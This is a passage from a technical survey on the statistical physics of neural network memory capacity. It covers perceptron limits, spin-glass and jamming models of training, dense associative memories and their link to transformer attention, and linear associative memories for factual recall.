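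Correlated inputs leave the limit at 2 if the required outputs are still independent coin flips, because Cover's count requires of the inputs only that any N be linearly independent. In a Hopfield network, however, the output required of a unit is an entry in the pattern. If the other entries help to predict it, the weights have less to store and more patterns fit. Correlated patterns can therefore raise the maximum capacity, as Kinzel reported, even though they lower the capacity of Hebb's rule.

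Near-duplicate patterns are harder to store robustly. If two patterns differ in d of a unit's inputs but require opposite outputs, the unit's margin cannot exceed √d. With a single differing input, the largest possible margin is 1, however few patterns the network stores.

### Does the figure of 2 carry over to larger models?

Several relatives of the perceptron also have a capacity of two constraints per weight. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (2025) finds that a perceptron restricted to a fixed fraction ρ of its N inputs can store 2ρN patterns, or 2 per remaining weight. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) studies a model with Nd² weights whose inputs are sequences of N vectors, each with d entries. Its capacity is two constraints per weight when its output must point to the correct side of a random direction for each input.

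Adding a hidden layer raises the limit. The easiest case to analyse is a tree, in which each hidden unit receives a separate share of the N inputs, and the output is the sign of a fixed combination of the hidden units' activities. Only the N weights into the hidden layer are trainable. Györgyi attributes the gain to a division of labour, in which each hidden unit can operate beyond its own capacity because other units make up for its errors.

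Capacity depends strongly on how the hidden units respond to their inputs. *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks* (2020) shows that if the hidden units output only a sign, the capacity per weight grows without limit as the layer widens. It levels off with smoother responses, such as the widely used ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

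Replica symmetry fails for these networks because their solutions no longer form a convex set. *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) calculates the capacity with Parisi's full correction, approximated by 100 steps of symmetry breaking.

| Hidden unit's response | Replica symmetry | One step | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
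| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Swish (a smoothed ReLU) | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
| Error function | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |

For ReLU, the replica-symmetric answer is 11% too high, whereas for the Hopfield model it was off by only 0.2%. One step of symmetry breaking removes nearly all the error. Annesi and colleagues found the limits in the last column by extrapolating with a scaling law that nobody has yet proved, so these values are not rigorous. They also assumed that the hidden layer is wide but has far fewer units than there are inputs, so that each hidden unit receives many inputs.

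In fully connected networks, where every hidden unit receives every input, calculations that assume replica symmetry can be badly wrong. Györgyi reports that they give capacities above a rigorous upper bound that Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin derived by extending Cover's count. One step of symmetry breaking brings the capacities back within the bound, but it was unclear whether further steps would change them much.

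The method also extends to a whole weight matrix that must pick the right output from a long list. For this task, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) obtains a limit of p log p/d² = ½, where p is the number of associations between vectors and d is the number of entries in each vector.

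## Whether training reaches the limit: spin-glass models of the error landscape

Good weights exist up to Gardner's limit, but training may not find them. It does find them for a single perceptron, and for a single weight matrix that must pick the right output from a long list, because both problems are convex. Giorlandino and colleagues trained such matrices with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, and perfect recall failed near the calculated limit of ½. The matrices held slightly more than the limit at the sizes tested, a finite-size effect that shrinks only as 1/log p. When the matrix was a product of two thinner ones, the problem was no longer convex, but recall still failed near the calculated limits (0.46 for an inner layer half as wide as the input, 0.31 for one a quarter as wide).

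All of these networks are linear apart from the final choice of output. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers have no such guarantee, and their training error can have many local minima. The energy of a spin glass also has many local minima, so physicists tried to apply spin-glass theory to the error landscape.

### A deep network as a spherical spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, wanted to explain why large networks trained from different random starts perform about equally well. They took a network of ReLU units with H layers of weights and one output. A path runs from one input to the output through one unit in each hidden layer. If all the units along it are on, the path contributes its input multiplied by its H weights. The network's output is the sum of these contributions, up to a constant factor.

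So far this is exact. To get from here to a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

- each path has its own independent, normally distributed input, although in a real network all the paths from one input share its value;
- each path is active with the same probability, whatever the input;
- many weights are redundant, so that a smaller number Λ of distinct weights, spread evenly over the connections, would give nearly the same outputs;
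- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Apart from constants, the training error then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X wᵢ wⱼ wₖ …,

where each term multiplies H weights by its own independent normal variable X. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose spins can take any real values as long as their squares average 1.

Mathematicians had already counted the points where the slope of this energy is zero. For large Λ, nearly all such points with an energy per weight above −E∞ = −2√((H−1)/H) are saddles with many directions leading down. The local minima lie in a narrow band between −E∞ and the lowest energy, −E₀. Most are near the top of the band, so gradient descent should stop there. Reaching the lowest energy would require crossing barriers whose height is proportional to Λ, which takes time exponential in Λ.

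Setting the logarithm of the expected number of minima to zero gives E₀. Random weights have an energy near zero, so E∞/E₀ is the share of the possible improvement that descent achieves.

| Layers of weights, H | E∞ | E₀ | Share achieved at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 1.789 | 1.888 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 89% |

The model therefore supports the idea that all local minima are about equally good, but less strongly for deeper networks.

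To test the idea, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The rescaled final losses varied less from run to run in larger networks, as they did in larger simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 at 25 hidden units to 0.41 at 500, so there is little point in seeking the lowest possible training loss in a large network.

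### Objections to the mapping

This experiment is weak evidence for the spin-glass theory. The networks had one hidden layer, which makes H = 2. The corresponding spin-glass energy is quadratic, and its only minima are a single lowest state and its reverse, so it has no band of minima. The comparison also used test losses, whereas the theory is about training losses.

A bigger problem for predicting memorisation is that the formula contains neither the number of training examples nor their labels. Without the number of examples, the model has no load, so it cannot define a capacity or distinguish a network with room for more examples from an overfull one.

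Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the mapping to networks whose connections can skip layers. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction to ReLU units but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later researchers largely stopped deriving explicit links to spin glasses and used them as a convenient test bed for gradient descent on rough landscapes.

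### Does training slow down like a glass?

If the training landscape were that of a spin glass, training should slow down as a glass does and get stuck above the lowest loss. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) tests for both effects. It compares training with the behaviour of a spherical spin glass with H = 3, suddenly cooled to a temperature of 0.5, below the 0.612 at which its motion becomes glassy.

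Glasses characteristically age, meaning that they change more slowly the more time has passed since cooling. To detect ageing in a network, one records the weights after a waiting time and measures their average squared change from then on. If the curves of this change against elapsed time coincide for different waiting times, the network is not ageing. In the spin glass the curves also have a plateau, because the system is temporarily confined to a small region.

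Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four networks, including a small image network with about 60,000 weights and an 18-layer one with about 20 million. The loss at first barely moved. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the weights aged. Once the loss was close to zero, ageing stopped and the weights drifted at random, at a rate set by the noise in the gradient, with no plateau. (The 18-layer network did not train long enough to reach this last stage cleanly.)

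The networks slowed down but did not get stuck. They reached the lowest possible loss, whereas a spin glass with as many variables would need an exponentially long time to get below the top of its band. Ageing also appeared in a network with 10,000 hidden units, which closely resembles a model that provably has no bad local minima, so ageing is not evidence of barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions, along which the loss hardly changes.

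Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut this network to 10 hidden units and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The loss levelled off well above zero, and the curves looked like those of the spin glass. They conjectured a phase transition between an easy phase, in which networks have more weights than they need, and a hard phase, in which they have too few.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, found a weaker resemblance to glasses. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by gradient descent with added random noise, whose strength acts as a temperature. Relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and the weights never became trapped as particles in a glass do. But the networks did show ageing at low temperatures, and the similarity between earlier and later weights decayed roughly as one over the square root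 of time, as a standard theory of glasses predicts.

### The jamming transition

The boundary between the two phases resembles the jamming transition of soft balls in a box, which repel each other only where they overlap. At low density the balls can all avoid overlapping, and the energy is zero. Above a critical density some must overlap, and the packing jams, or becomes rigid. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, matched the positions of the balls to the weights of a network and each pair of balls to a training example. With p examples and N weights in the whole network, the density corresponds to p/N.

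For the match to be exact, an example must stop contributing to the loss once the network fits it. Geiger and colleagues therefore used the hinge loss. If the label y is +1 or −1 and the network's output is f, an example adds ½(½ − yf)² to the loss when yf is below ½ and nothing otherwise. A network can always scale up its output, so it can fit every example as long as its outputs have the correct signs.

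Counting directions shows why a network with enough weights should not get stuck at a local minimum with positive loss. At such a minimum, the curvature of the loss has two parts. The first curves upwards in at most as many directions as there are unfitted examples, and the second curves downwards in some fraction C₀ of the N directions. No direction can curve downwards overall at a minimum, so there must be at least C₀N unfitted examples. There are only p examples, so these minima cannot exist when p is less than C₀N.

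For random data and ReLU units, Geiger and colleagues argue that C₀ is ½. They also found that kinks in the loss of a ReLU network can hold between 21% and 25% of the directions in place. Subtracting this from ½ leaves about a quarter, so a network with more than four weights per example should never get stuck. The argument is not a proof, and it assumes that the output responds to every weight, which fails if, for instance, a bad starting point switches off a whole layer.

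In practice, far fewer weights were enough. Geiger and colleagues trained networks of about 8000 weights on random inputs with random labels. The networks fitted every example at ratios up to 2.8 examples per weight. Above 2.9, the number of unfitted examples jumped to about 0.75 per weight. Between these two ratios, the loss was still changing after ten million steps. The number of weights needed grew in proportion to the number of examples and did not depend on depth.

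With random labels, networks at this boundary memorise about 2.8 bits per weight. This is higher than the perceptron's limit of 2 and the 2.65 that Annesi and colleagues calculated for wide ReLU trees, but the networks tested here were fully connected, so the figures are not directly comparable. Because training found the weights, 2.8 is a lower bound on what such a network can store. The boundary shifted slightly with the training method, which Geiger and colleagues take as a sign that the networks just past it were stuck in local minima.

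Measured capacity also depends on the training budget. In shorter runs on large data sets, errors remained at every network size tested, so there was no boundary to measure. Anyone who measures capacity by training should check that longer training does not change the result.

Real data needed fewer weights than random data. For MNIST digits, reduced to ten numbers per image and labelled odd or even, the number of unfitted examples jumped to about 0.5 per weight. The saving seemed to increase with the number of images, so the number of weights needed may grow more slowly than the number of images. *Memorization With Neural Nets* supports this with an algorithm that constructs a three-layer network to fit a given two-class data set. The number of weights the network needs depends on the shapes and relative positions of the classes. A capacity measured on random labels is therefore likely to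 underestimate how many real examples a network can fit, and the network may fit them without memorising each one individually.

The boundary also affects performance on new data. In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2018), the test error fell as the network grew, rose to a sharp peak at the transition, then slowly fell towards a constant. This pattern is now called double descent, and researchers have since looked for it in language models. Stopping training early removed the peak, so overfitting was worst when the network had only just enough weights to fit its training data.

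### Learning near the boundary: results from 2025 and 2026

The jamming studies located the boundary by experiment. Theories of what a deep network learns have mostly excluded the region near it by assuming that the network is extremely wide or has much less data than weights. *Gibbs measures from deep shaped multilayer perceptrons* (2026) finds that, even then, how the network learns depends on depth times the number of examples, divided by width. If this ratio is close to zero, the network behaves like a method with fixed features. Otherwise, its features adapt to the data.

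Barbier, Camilli and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer, given about as many examples as it has weights, in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025). They extended the theory to deeper networks in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), published in Physical Review X in 2026. The hidden layers are about as wide as the input, and the number of examples grows as the square of the input dimension d.

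The question is now how well a network can learn a rule, rather than how many random labels it can memorise. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, with some noise, and a "student" with the same architecture tries to learn the teacher's rule. The student also knows the noise level and the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from. The theory gives the lowest error on new inputs that any method could achieve with the same data.

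With little data, the best student learns at most a quadratic approximation of the teacher's rule, and none of its hidden units resembles any of the teacher's. Beyond a critical amount of data, its hidden units begin to align with individual units of the teacher, a change called specialisation, and the error falls. The units with the strongest influence on the output align first. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input align before later ones.

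Training often fails to reach the limit. Barbier and colleagues trained student networks with one hidden layer from random weights, using either Adam or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that samples weights in proportion to how well they explain the data. In one test, the networks had up to 200 inputs and half as many hidden units, with six examples per weight. The error fell quickly to the level the theory predicts for an unspecialised student and then stayed there. When the weights from the hidden layer to the output took only a few distinct values, the time needed to escape this level grew exponentially with the number of inputs. When these weights were normally distributed, the tests were inconclusive.

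The plateau is metastable, as the retrieval states of a Hopfield network can be. Here, though, metastability is a drawback because it keeps the student from reaching a better solution.

Adding hidden units to the student lowered its error but did not make it specialise. With ReLU units, an ordinary student trained with Adam stalled at twice the error of an ideal unspecialised student, which averages over all plausible settings of the weights. An average over s independent settings has (s + 1)/s times the ideal error. A student with five times as many hidden units as the teacher reached 1.2 times the ideal error, the value for s = 5. Extra weights make training data easier to fit, as the jamming experiments showed, but they did not lead this student to the teacher's rule.

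The theory describes the possible end states and their errors, but not how training moves between them. The team's next goal is to find out whether practical training methods can reach the ideal performance, according to *How AI learns*, a news item from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where several of the researchers work.

The calculation uses replicas and is not a proof. It assumes that the outputs of teacher and student are jointly Gaussian, which simulations support. With three or more hidden layers, it also requires a modified activation function. For units that square their input, an exact result rules out specialisation, but the replica equations seem to predict it when the hidden layer is narrower than the input, although their free energy is off by at most about 1%. Barbier and colleagues suspect that numerical error may be the cause.

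They also replaced the random inputs with MNIST images. The theory still predicted the best achievable error well, except when there was little data. However, a random teacher network still supplied the labels, so the test shows that the theory can work with realistic inputs, but not whether it works on a real task such as recognising the digits.

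## Networks with sharper energies, and attention

The limits so far, 0.138N patterns for Hebb's rule and 2N for the best possible weights, apply to networks whose units interact in pairs. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, lifted this restriction by changing the energy. Hopfield's energy adds up the squared overlaps with the stored patterns. Krotov and Hopfield used a higher power n:

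E = −Σ (ξ·s)ⁿ,

where ξ·s = Σ ξᵢsᵢ is N times the overlap and the outer sum runs over the patterns. Setting n = 2 gives Hopfield's network again, apart from constants. With a larger n, one close match lowers the energy far more than many weak ones. Networks of this kind are dense associative memories.

A network of three units shows the effect. Take the four patterns (−1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1). In any of these states, ξ·s is 3 for the matching pattern and −1 for the other three. The remaining four states are the negatives of these patterns, so the values are −3, 1, 1 and 1. With n = 2, all eight states have energy −12 and the network stores nothing. With n = 3, the four patterns have energy −24 and the other states +24, so the network stores more patterns than it has units.

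### The signal-to-noise estimate again

As before, we start the network in a stored pattern and ask whether a unit flips. Each stored pattern pushes the unit towards its own entry, with a strength proportional to (ξ·s)^(n−1). The correct pattern pushes with strength N^(n−1). For any other pattern, ξ·s is about √N times a standard normal variable z, so the push is N^((n−1)/2) z^(n−1), with a random sign. The mean square of z^(n−1) is

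(2n − 3)!! = 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3),

which is 1 for n = 2, 3 for n = 3 and 15 for n = 4. With p patterns, the noise therefore has variance (2n − 3)!! p N^(n−1), and the chance of a flip is

P = ½ erfc(√(N^(n−1) / (2(2n − 3)!! p))).

For exact recall of a typical pattern, the earlier argument about the worst of the N noise values now gives the limit

p < N^(n−1) / (2(2n − 3)!! ln N).

For n = 3 and N = 1000, the capacity is 1,000,000/(2 × 3 × 6.91), or about 24,000 patterns, compared with 72 for n = 2.

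| Power n | Exact recall, 100 units | Exact recall, 1000 units | Share of capacity left if 10% of entries start wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 72 | 64% |
| 3 | 360 | 24,000 | 41% |
| 4 | 7,200 | 4.8 million | 26% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 690 million | 17% |

In the last column, the network must repair the damage in one round of updates. Damage to a fraction r of the entries multiplies the signal by (1 − 2r)^(n−1), so networks with sharper energies lose more of their capacity.

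The growth law is more reliable than the constant. Some terms in the expansion of the nth power contain the same unit more than once. *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* leaves these terms out, which replaces (2n − 3)!! with (n − 1)! and raises the estimate for n = 3 and N = 1000 from 24,000 to 36,000. *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) proved that exact recall works up to the limit with (2n − 3)!! for a closely related update rule.

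Krotov and Hopfield also estimated the capacity when a few errors are acceptable, by allowing 0.5% of units to flip. They write that this reproduces the well-known capacity of 0.14N for n = 2, but 0.5% gives 0.15N. They call the threshold arbitrary. The estimate covers only the first update, so it omits the feedback that causes the classical collapse.

Imperfect couplings lower the constant in the capacity formula but don't change how capacity grows with network size. In the calculation with synaptic noise, each pattern adds +1 or −1 to every coupling, and random noise of variance v reduces capacity as much as v extra patterns would. Deleting a fifth of the couplings at random reduces capacity by a fifth. If a pairwise network keeps only the sign of each coupling, its capacity falls to 2/π, or 64%, of the original, but each coupling needs only one bit. Networks with such simplified couplings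 can therefore store more per bit of memory than the intact network.

### Exponential energies

Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential, E = −Σ e^(ξ·s). They proved that this network can store e^(αN) random patterns, all exactly stable, for any α below (ln 2)/2, or just under 2^(N/2) patterns at most.

Counting close pairs explains the limit. The chance that a random pattern has an overlap of at least x with a given state is about e^(−N·I(x)), where

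I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

If a fraction r of a copy's entries is wrong, the copy has an overlap of 1 − 2r with its original pattern, and recall may fail when another pattern overlaps the copy as much. With one damaged copy of each pattern, there are about e^(2αN) pairs of a copy and a wrong pattern. Pairs this close are therefore unlikely only if α is below I(1 − 2r)/2, which is the condition in the theorem.

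For 100 units, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ patterns with no damage, 100 million with 10% damage and 700 with 25% damage. The basins of attraction shrink to nothing only as the load approaches 2^(N/2).

### One update is one step of attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, let the state x and the patterns ξ be lists of real numbers. Apart from constants, their energy is

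E(x) = −(1/β) ln Σ e^(β ξ·x) + ½|x|².

The number β sets how sharply the network favours the best match, and the last term keeps x from growing without limit. Differentiating the logarithm gives a weighted average of the patterns, so the slope of the energy is

x − Σ w ξ, with w = e^(β ξ·x) / Σ e^(β ξ·x).

Subtracting the slope from x, which is a downhill step of size one, gives the update rule

x_new = Σ w ξ.

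If β ξ·x is 5 for one pattern, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, the first pattern receives 97.6% of the weight, and one step brings x close to that pattern.

The weights w are the softmax of the scores β ξ·x, as in transformer attention. For each token, an attention head scores a query vector against the key vectors of the tokens in the context, turns the scores into weights by softmax, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The update rule is attention with x as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. A transformer also multiplies its vectors by learned matrices to produce queries, keys and values, and usually sets β to 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key.

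This partly answers the earlier objection that a transformer does not settle into a low point. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the error after one step shrinks exponentially with the separation between patterns, so one step is enough if the patterns are well separated. However, the equivalence covers one attention layer at a time. Successive layers have different weights and stored vectors, so they do not descend a common energy.

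If no pattern stands out, the state moves to the average of all of them. If a group of similar patterns is well separated from the rest, the state can settle at that group's average, which is much like a mixture state. In trained transformers, Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while heads in later layers average over subsets.

They also proved that capacity grows exponentially with vector length, but the guarantee is weak for short vectors. In their two worked examples, which allow a 0.1% chance of failure, it covers only about 7 patterns for vectors of 20 entries and 11 for vectors of 75 entries.

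### Why the competitors form a random energy model

Carlo Lucibello and Marc Mézard calculated the limit itself in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*. Suppose the network stores e^(αN) patterns, each with a squared length of about N, and starts at one of them. Inside the logarithm, that pattern contributes e^(βN), and each other pattern ξ contributes e^(β ξ·x), where x is the network's state. The starting pattern is stable if its term is larger than the sum of the others.

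A typical competitor has an overlap of only about 1/√N with x, but among exponentially many competitors a few lie much closer, and the exponential greatly magnifies their terms. The sum is therefore not Gaussian noise. *Geometric Entropy and Retrieval Phase Transitions in Continuous Thermal Dense Associative Memory* (2026) also drops the Gaussian approximation at exponential load.

The sum has the form of the partition function of the random energy model, a simple spin glass that Bernard Derrida introduced around 1980. In that model, every state has its own independent random energy. Here, each competing pattern corresponds to a state, and its overlap with x to that state's energy. The overlaps are independent because the patterns are.

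The calculation is short if the patterns have normally distributed entries. The number of competitors with overlap ε is about e^(N(α − ε²/2)), so there are none beyond ε = √(2α). Each contributes e^(βNε), and the sum is dominated by the overlap that maximises

α − ε²/2 + βε.

If β is below √(2α), the maximum is at ε = β. Exponentially many patterns share the noise, which totals e^(N(α + β²/2)). If β is larger, the maximum would lie where there are no patterns, so the few closest competitors dominate and the noise is e^(Nβ√(2α)). Physicists call this change condensation. Comparing the noise with e^(βN) shows that a typical pattern is stable if

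α < β − β²/2 for β up to 1, and α < ½ for any larger β.

Requiring every pattern to be stable is a stricter condition. An exponentially large set contains exponentially rare patterns, including some that are unusually short and others so long that they interfere with the recall of their neighbours. For large β, Lucibello and Mézard could guarantee recall of all the patterns only up to α = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. When all the patterns have the same length, the two limits coincide and grow without bound as ½ ln β, although the basins become very small.

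*The Capacity of Modern Hopfield Networks under the Data Manifold Hypothesis* (Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to patterns of ±1 entries. The condition for a typical pattern simplifies to α < β − ln cosh β. This upper bound on α is 0.57 at β = 1 and approaches ln 2 for large β. At α = ln 2, the number of stored patterns equals the number of possible patterns, 2ᴺ.

The method also gives a basin size. One step recovers a pattern from a randomly damaged copy if the copy's overlap with the pattern exceeds the noise level. With normally distributed patterns, α = 0.1 and β = 1, that level is √0.2, or about 0.45. Raising β further does not enlarge the basin, because the noise has condensed and the closest competing pattern sets the boundary. Lucibello and Mézard conjecture that taking more steps does not enlarge it either. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*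 (2025) has since followed recall over time for Hopfield's network and for power-law energies, but the exponential case remains open.

Their simulations agree reasonably well with the theory after extrapolation to large N. With exponentially many patterns, only small networks are practical to simulate.

### Patterns near a low-dimensional surface

Images and text do not fill the space of possible patterns evenly. Achilli and colleagues modelled this by generating each pattern of N entries from only D hidden numbers. Capacity fell as D shrank, even though the average distance between patterns does not depend on D. The average matters little because the noise comes from the rare patterns that lie unusually close.

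*Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks* (2026) finds that capacity also remains exponential but falls as the surface shrinks in networks that store pairs of a cue and a target. For patterns of signs, the overlap due to shared hidden numbers is typically (2/π)/√D, compared with 1/√N for independent random patterns. The extra correlation therefore becomes important once D is below (2/π)²N, or about 0.4N.

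Achilli and colleagues found that, with unlimited data on a flat surface and β = 1, one update moves any state onto the surface, where every point is stable. The network has learned the surface and no longer distinguishes stored examples from unstored ones. The energy for patterns of equal length also describes a diffusion model that has memorised its training images, so the theory can be tested on image generators.

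### Where the extra patterns are kept

A capacity of N² or e^(αN) is consistent with the earlier limits on information per weight. Those limits relate the number of patterns to the number of weights in a pairwise network, and the networks in this section need to store many more numbers than a pairwise network does.

A network with n = 3 and 1000 units has about 166 million distinct three-unit couplings. It can recall 36,000 patterns exactly, which contain 36 million bits, or 0.22 bits per coupling. The pairwise network stores 0.14 bits per coupling by the same criterion. The general formula is n/(2 ln N), so for a given n the bits per coupling do not increase with network size. Cover's count also applies if one treats products of two units as the inputs. About half a million couplings lead into each unit, so even the best couplings could keep at most about a million random patterns stable.

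The usual alternative is to keep the patterns themselves and compute the energy from them. Each pattern then takes up N binary numbers and supplies N bits, or one bit per number. An exponential network with 100 units and α = 0.2 holds 485 million patterns, which occupy about 6 gigabytes, and every update compares the state with all of them. Lucibello and Mézard acknowledge that these requirements grow exponentially with N. The capacity of such a network is the number of patterns it can tell apart when they are stored separately.

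Claims of exponential capacity in small networks should also be checked against the number of weights. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) reports that the number of stable states grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons. A modest number of weights cannot specify exponentially many unrelated patterns, so most of these states must be combinations of shared parts.

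A network can also learn its stored vectors instead of copying them from data. Krotov and Hopfield trained 2000 of them to classify the 60,000 training images of MNIST. With n = 2 or 3, the vectors did not look like digits, and the network used several of them for each image. With large n, they became prototypes of whole digits. The number of stored vectors is therefore a poor measure of how many training images a network has memorised.

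In attention, the stored vectors are the keys and values of the tokens in the context, so the memory they occupy grows with every token. The theory in this section describes finding an item in that context. The number of facts a model can hold in its weights has to be calculated separately.

### How many tokens can a head tell apart?

Lucibello and Mézard also analysed the 1/√d scaling that transformers use. If the keys are random with squared length d and the query equals one of them, the matching key has a score of √d, while the other scores are close to standard normal. The limit is about e^(√d) keys for any reasonable distribution of patterns, and simulations with random patterns support this limit.

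To leading order, this is about 3000 keys for d = 64 and 82,000 for d = 128. But an unrelated key contributes e^½, or 1.65, on average, so with d = 64 the matching key's share of the weight falls to one half at about 1800 keys. If the matching key must receive 90% of the weight, the limit is about 200 keys.

These numbers do not limit a model's context window, because training can lengthen the queries and keys. Doubling every score raises the limit for d = 64 from e⁸ to e¹⁶, or almost 9 million. The theory does predict that attention with fixed sharpness eventually spreads out as the context grows. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, calls this problem "attention fading" and counters it by scaling the scores.

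### How sharpness must grow with context length

Theories agree that sharpness must increase with the number of tokens n, but they disagree about how fast.

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, applied the random energy model to transformers before training, when the weights are random and the attention scores are Gaussian. For n unrelated tokens, the transition comes when the standard deviation of the scores is √(2 ln n), which is 3.7 for 1024 tokens and 5.3 for a million. Below this threshold, attention is nearly uniform and the tokens' vectors become alike, while above it each token attends to a few arbitrary others. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) derives the same threshold.

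Giorlandino and Goldt tested the theory on 60-layer transformers. The theory closely predicted how similar the tokens' vectors became from layer to layer, and networks that started in either failure regime did not train. In simulations with 1024 tokens, the transition was visible but differed from the infinite-length prediction. *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) measures this finite-size effect with 16, 64 and 256 keys. At the threshold, attention is still spread over the equivalent of 3 to 6 keys, and it narrows to about 2 only at twice the threshold. To return a single item, a head therefore needs much sharper attention than the formula predicts.

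Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, obtained a faster law from a different model, in which each token has similarity 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. A token gives itself weight e^β and all the others together about n e^(ρβ). These are equal when

β = ln n / (1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, this value is 13.8 for a thousand tokens and 27.6 for a million. Below it, attention averages over all tokens, and above it, each token attends only to itself. Chen and colleagues proved that the growth is still logarithmic when the similarities vary within a fixed range.

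The laws differ because the best match behaves differently in each model as the context grows. With independent Gaussian scores, the highest score grows as √(2 ln n), so longer contexts contain better matches and the sharpness can grow more slowly. In Chen and colleagues' model, the gap between the best score and the rest stays the same. In practice, Qwen and SSMax multiply the scores by a factor proportional to ln n, while YaRN's factor grows as (ln n)². Going from a thousand tokens to a million multiplies the sharpness by 1.4 under the Gaussian law, by 2 under ln n and by 4 under (ln n)².

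Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, showed that no single law holds for all models. They count the number N(t) of tokens whose scores lie within a gap t of the highest, and define

Λ = the largest value of ln N(t)/t over all gaps t.

Softmax cannot separate the highest-scoring tokens if β is far below Λ, and it gives one token all the weight if β is far above Λ. In Chen and colleagues' model, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at the gap 1 − ρ, so Λ is ln n/(1 − ρ), as expected. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also concludes that the keys closest to the query, rather than the overall shape of the context, determine the critical sharpness.

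Hayase and Karakida then tested the rule on real models. They wrote the sharpness as (ln n)^ξ and compared the best exponent ξ with the one they calculated from attention scores alone. For Qwen-7B-Chat, the best exponent was the one with which the model predicted text most accurately in contexts longer than its training window of 8192 tokens. For a GPT model with 124 million weights, they made the sharpness at each position a learned parameter and fitted an exponent to the learned values.

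| Model | Context (tokens) | Best exponent | Exponent from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 16,384 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 32,768 | 2.0 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| GPT, 124 million weights | up to 1,024 | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The calculated exponents are on the correct side of 1 in every case, and the results for both models favour other rules over the plain ln n rule. The exponent for the small GPT model is closer to the Gaussian value of ½, while Qwen's is closer to YaRN's rule. But the calculation requires scores from an existing model. A prediction made before training would require deriving those scores from the architecture, the data and the course of training, and Hayase and Karakida leave open how to do this.

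## Predicting how many facts a weight matrix can hold

Attention retrieves items from the context. If a language model names the capital of France when the answer isn't in its context, the association must come from its weights. The simplest model of how weights store associations is a linear associative memory, a single d × d matrix W.

### Facts as pairs of vectors

Each fact pairs an input vector e, which might stand for France, with an output vector u, which might stand for Paris. Both vectors have d entries. Given e, the memory multiplies it by the weight matrix W and scores every possible output by its dot product with We. Recall succeeds if the correct output has the highest score, a criterion called top-1 recall. For p facts, the theory assumes that the entries of all p inputs and p outputs are independent and normally distributed. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in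 Learning Associative Memory* (2026) uses countries and their capitals as its example.

The criterion comes from language models, which choose the next token in the same way, by producing a vector and taking its dot product with the output vector of every token (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, 2026). According to *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), a study of how a newer training method affects factual recall, the linear memory is useful because it separates storage from everything else a transformer does.

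Top-1 recall is a weaker requirement than recall in a Hopfield network. The matrix's output may be a poor copy of the correct output, as long as every other candidate output scores lower. This is why the number of facts, p, can be far larger than the vector dimension, d.

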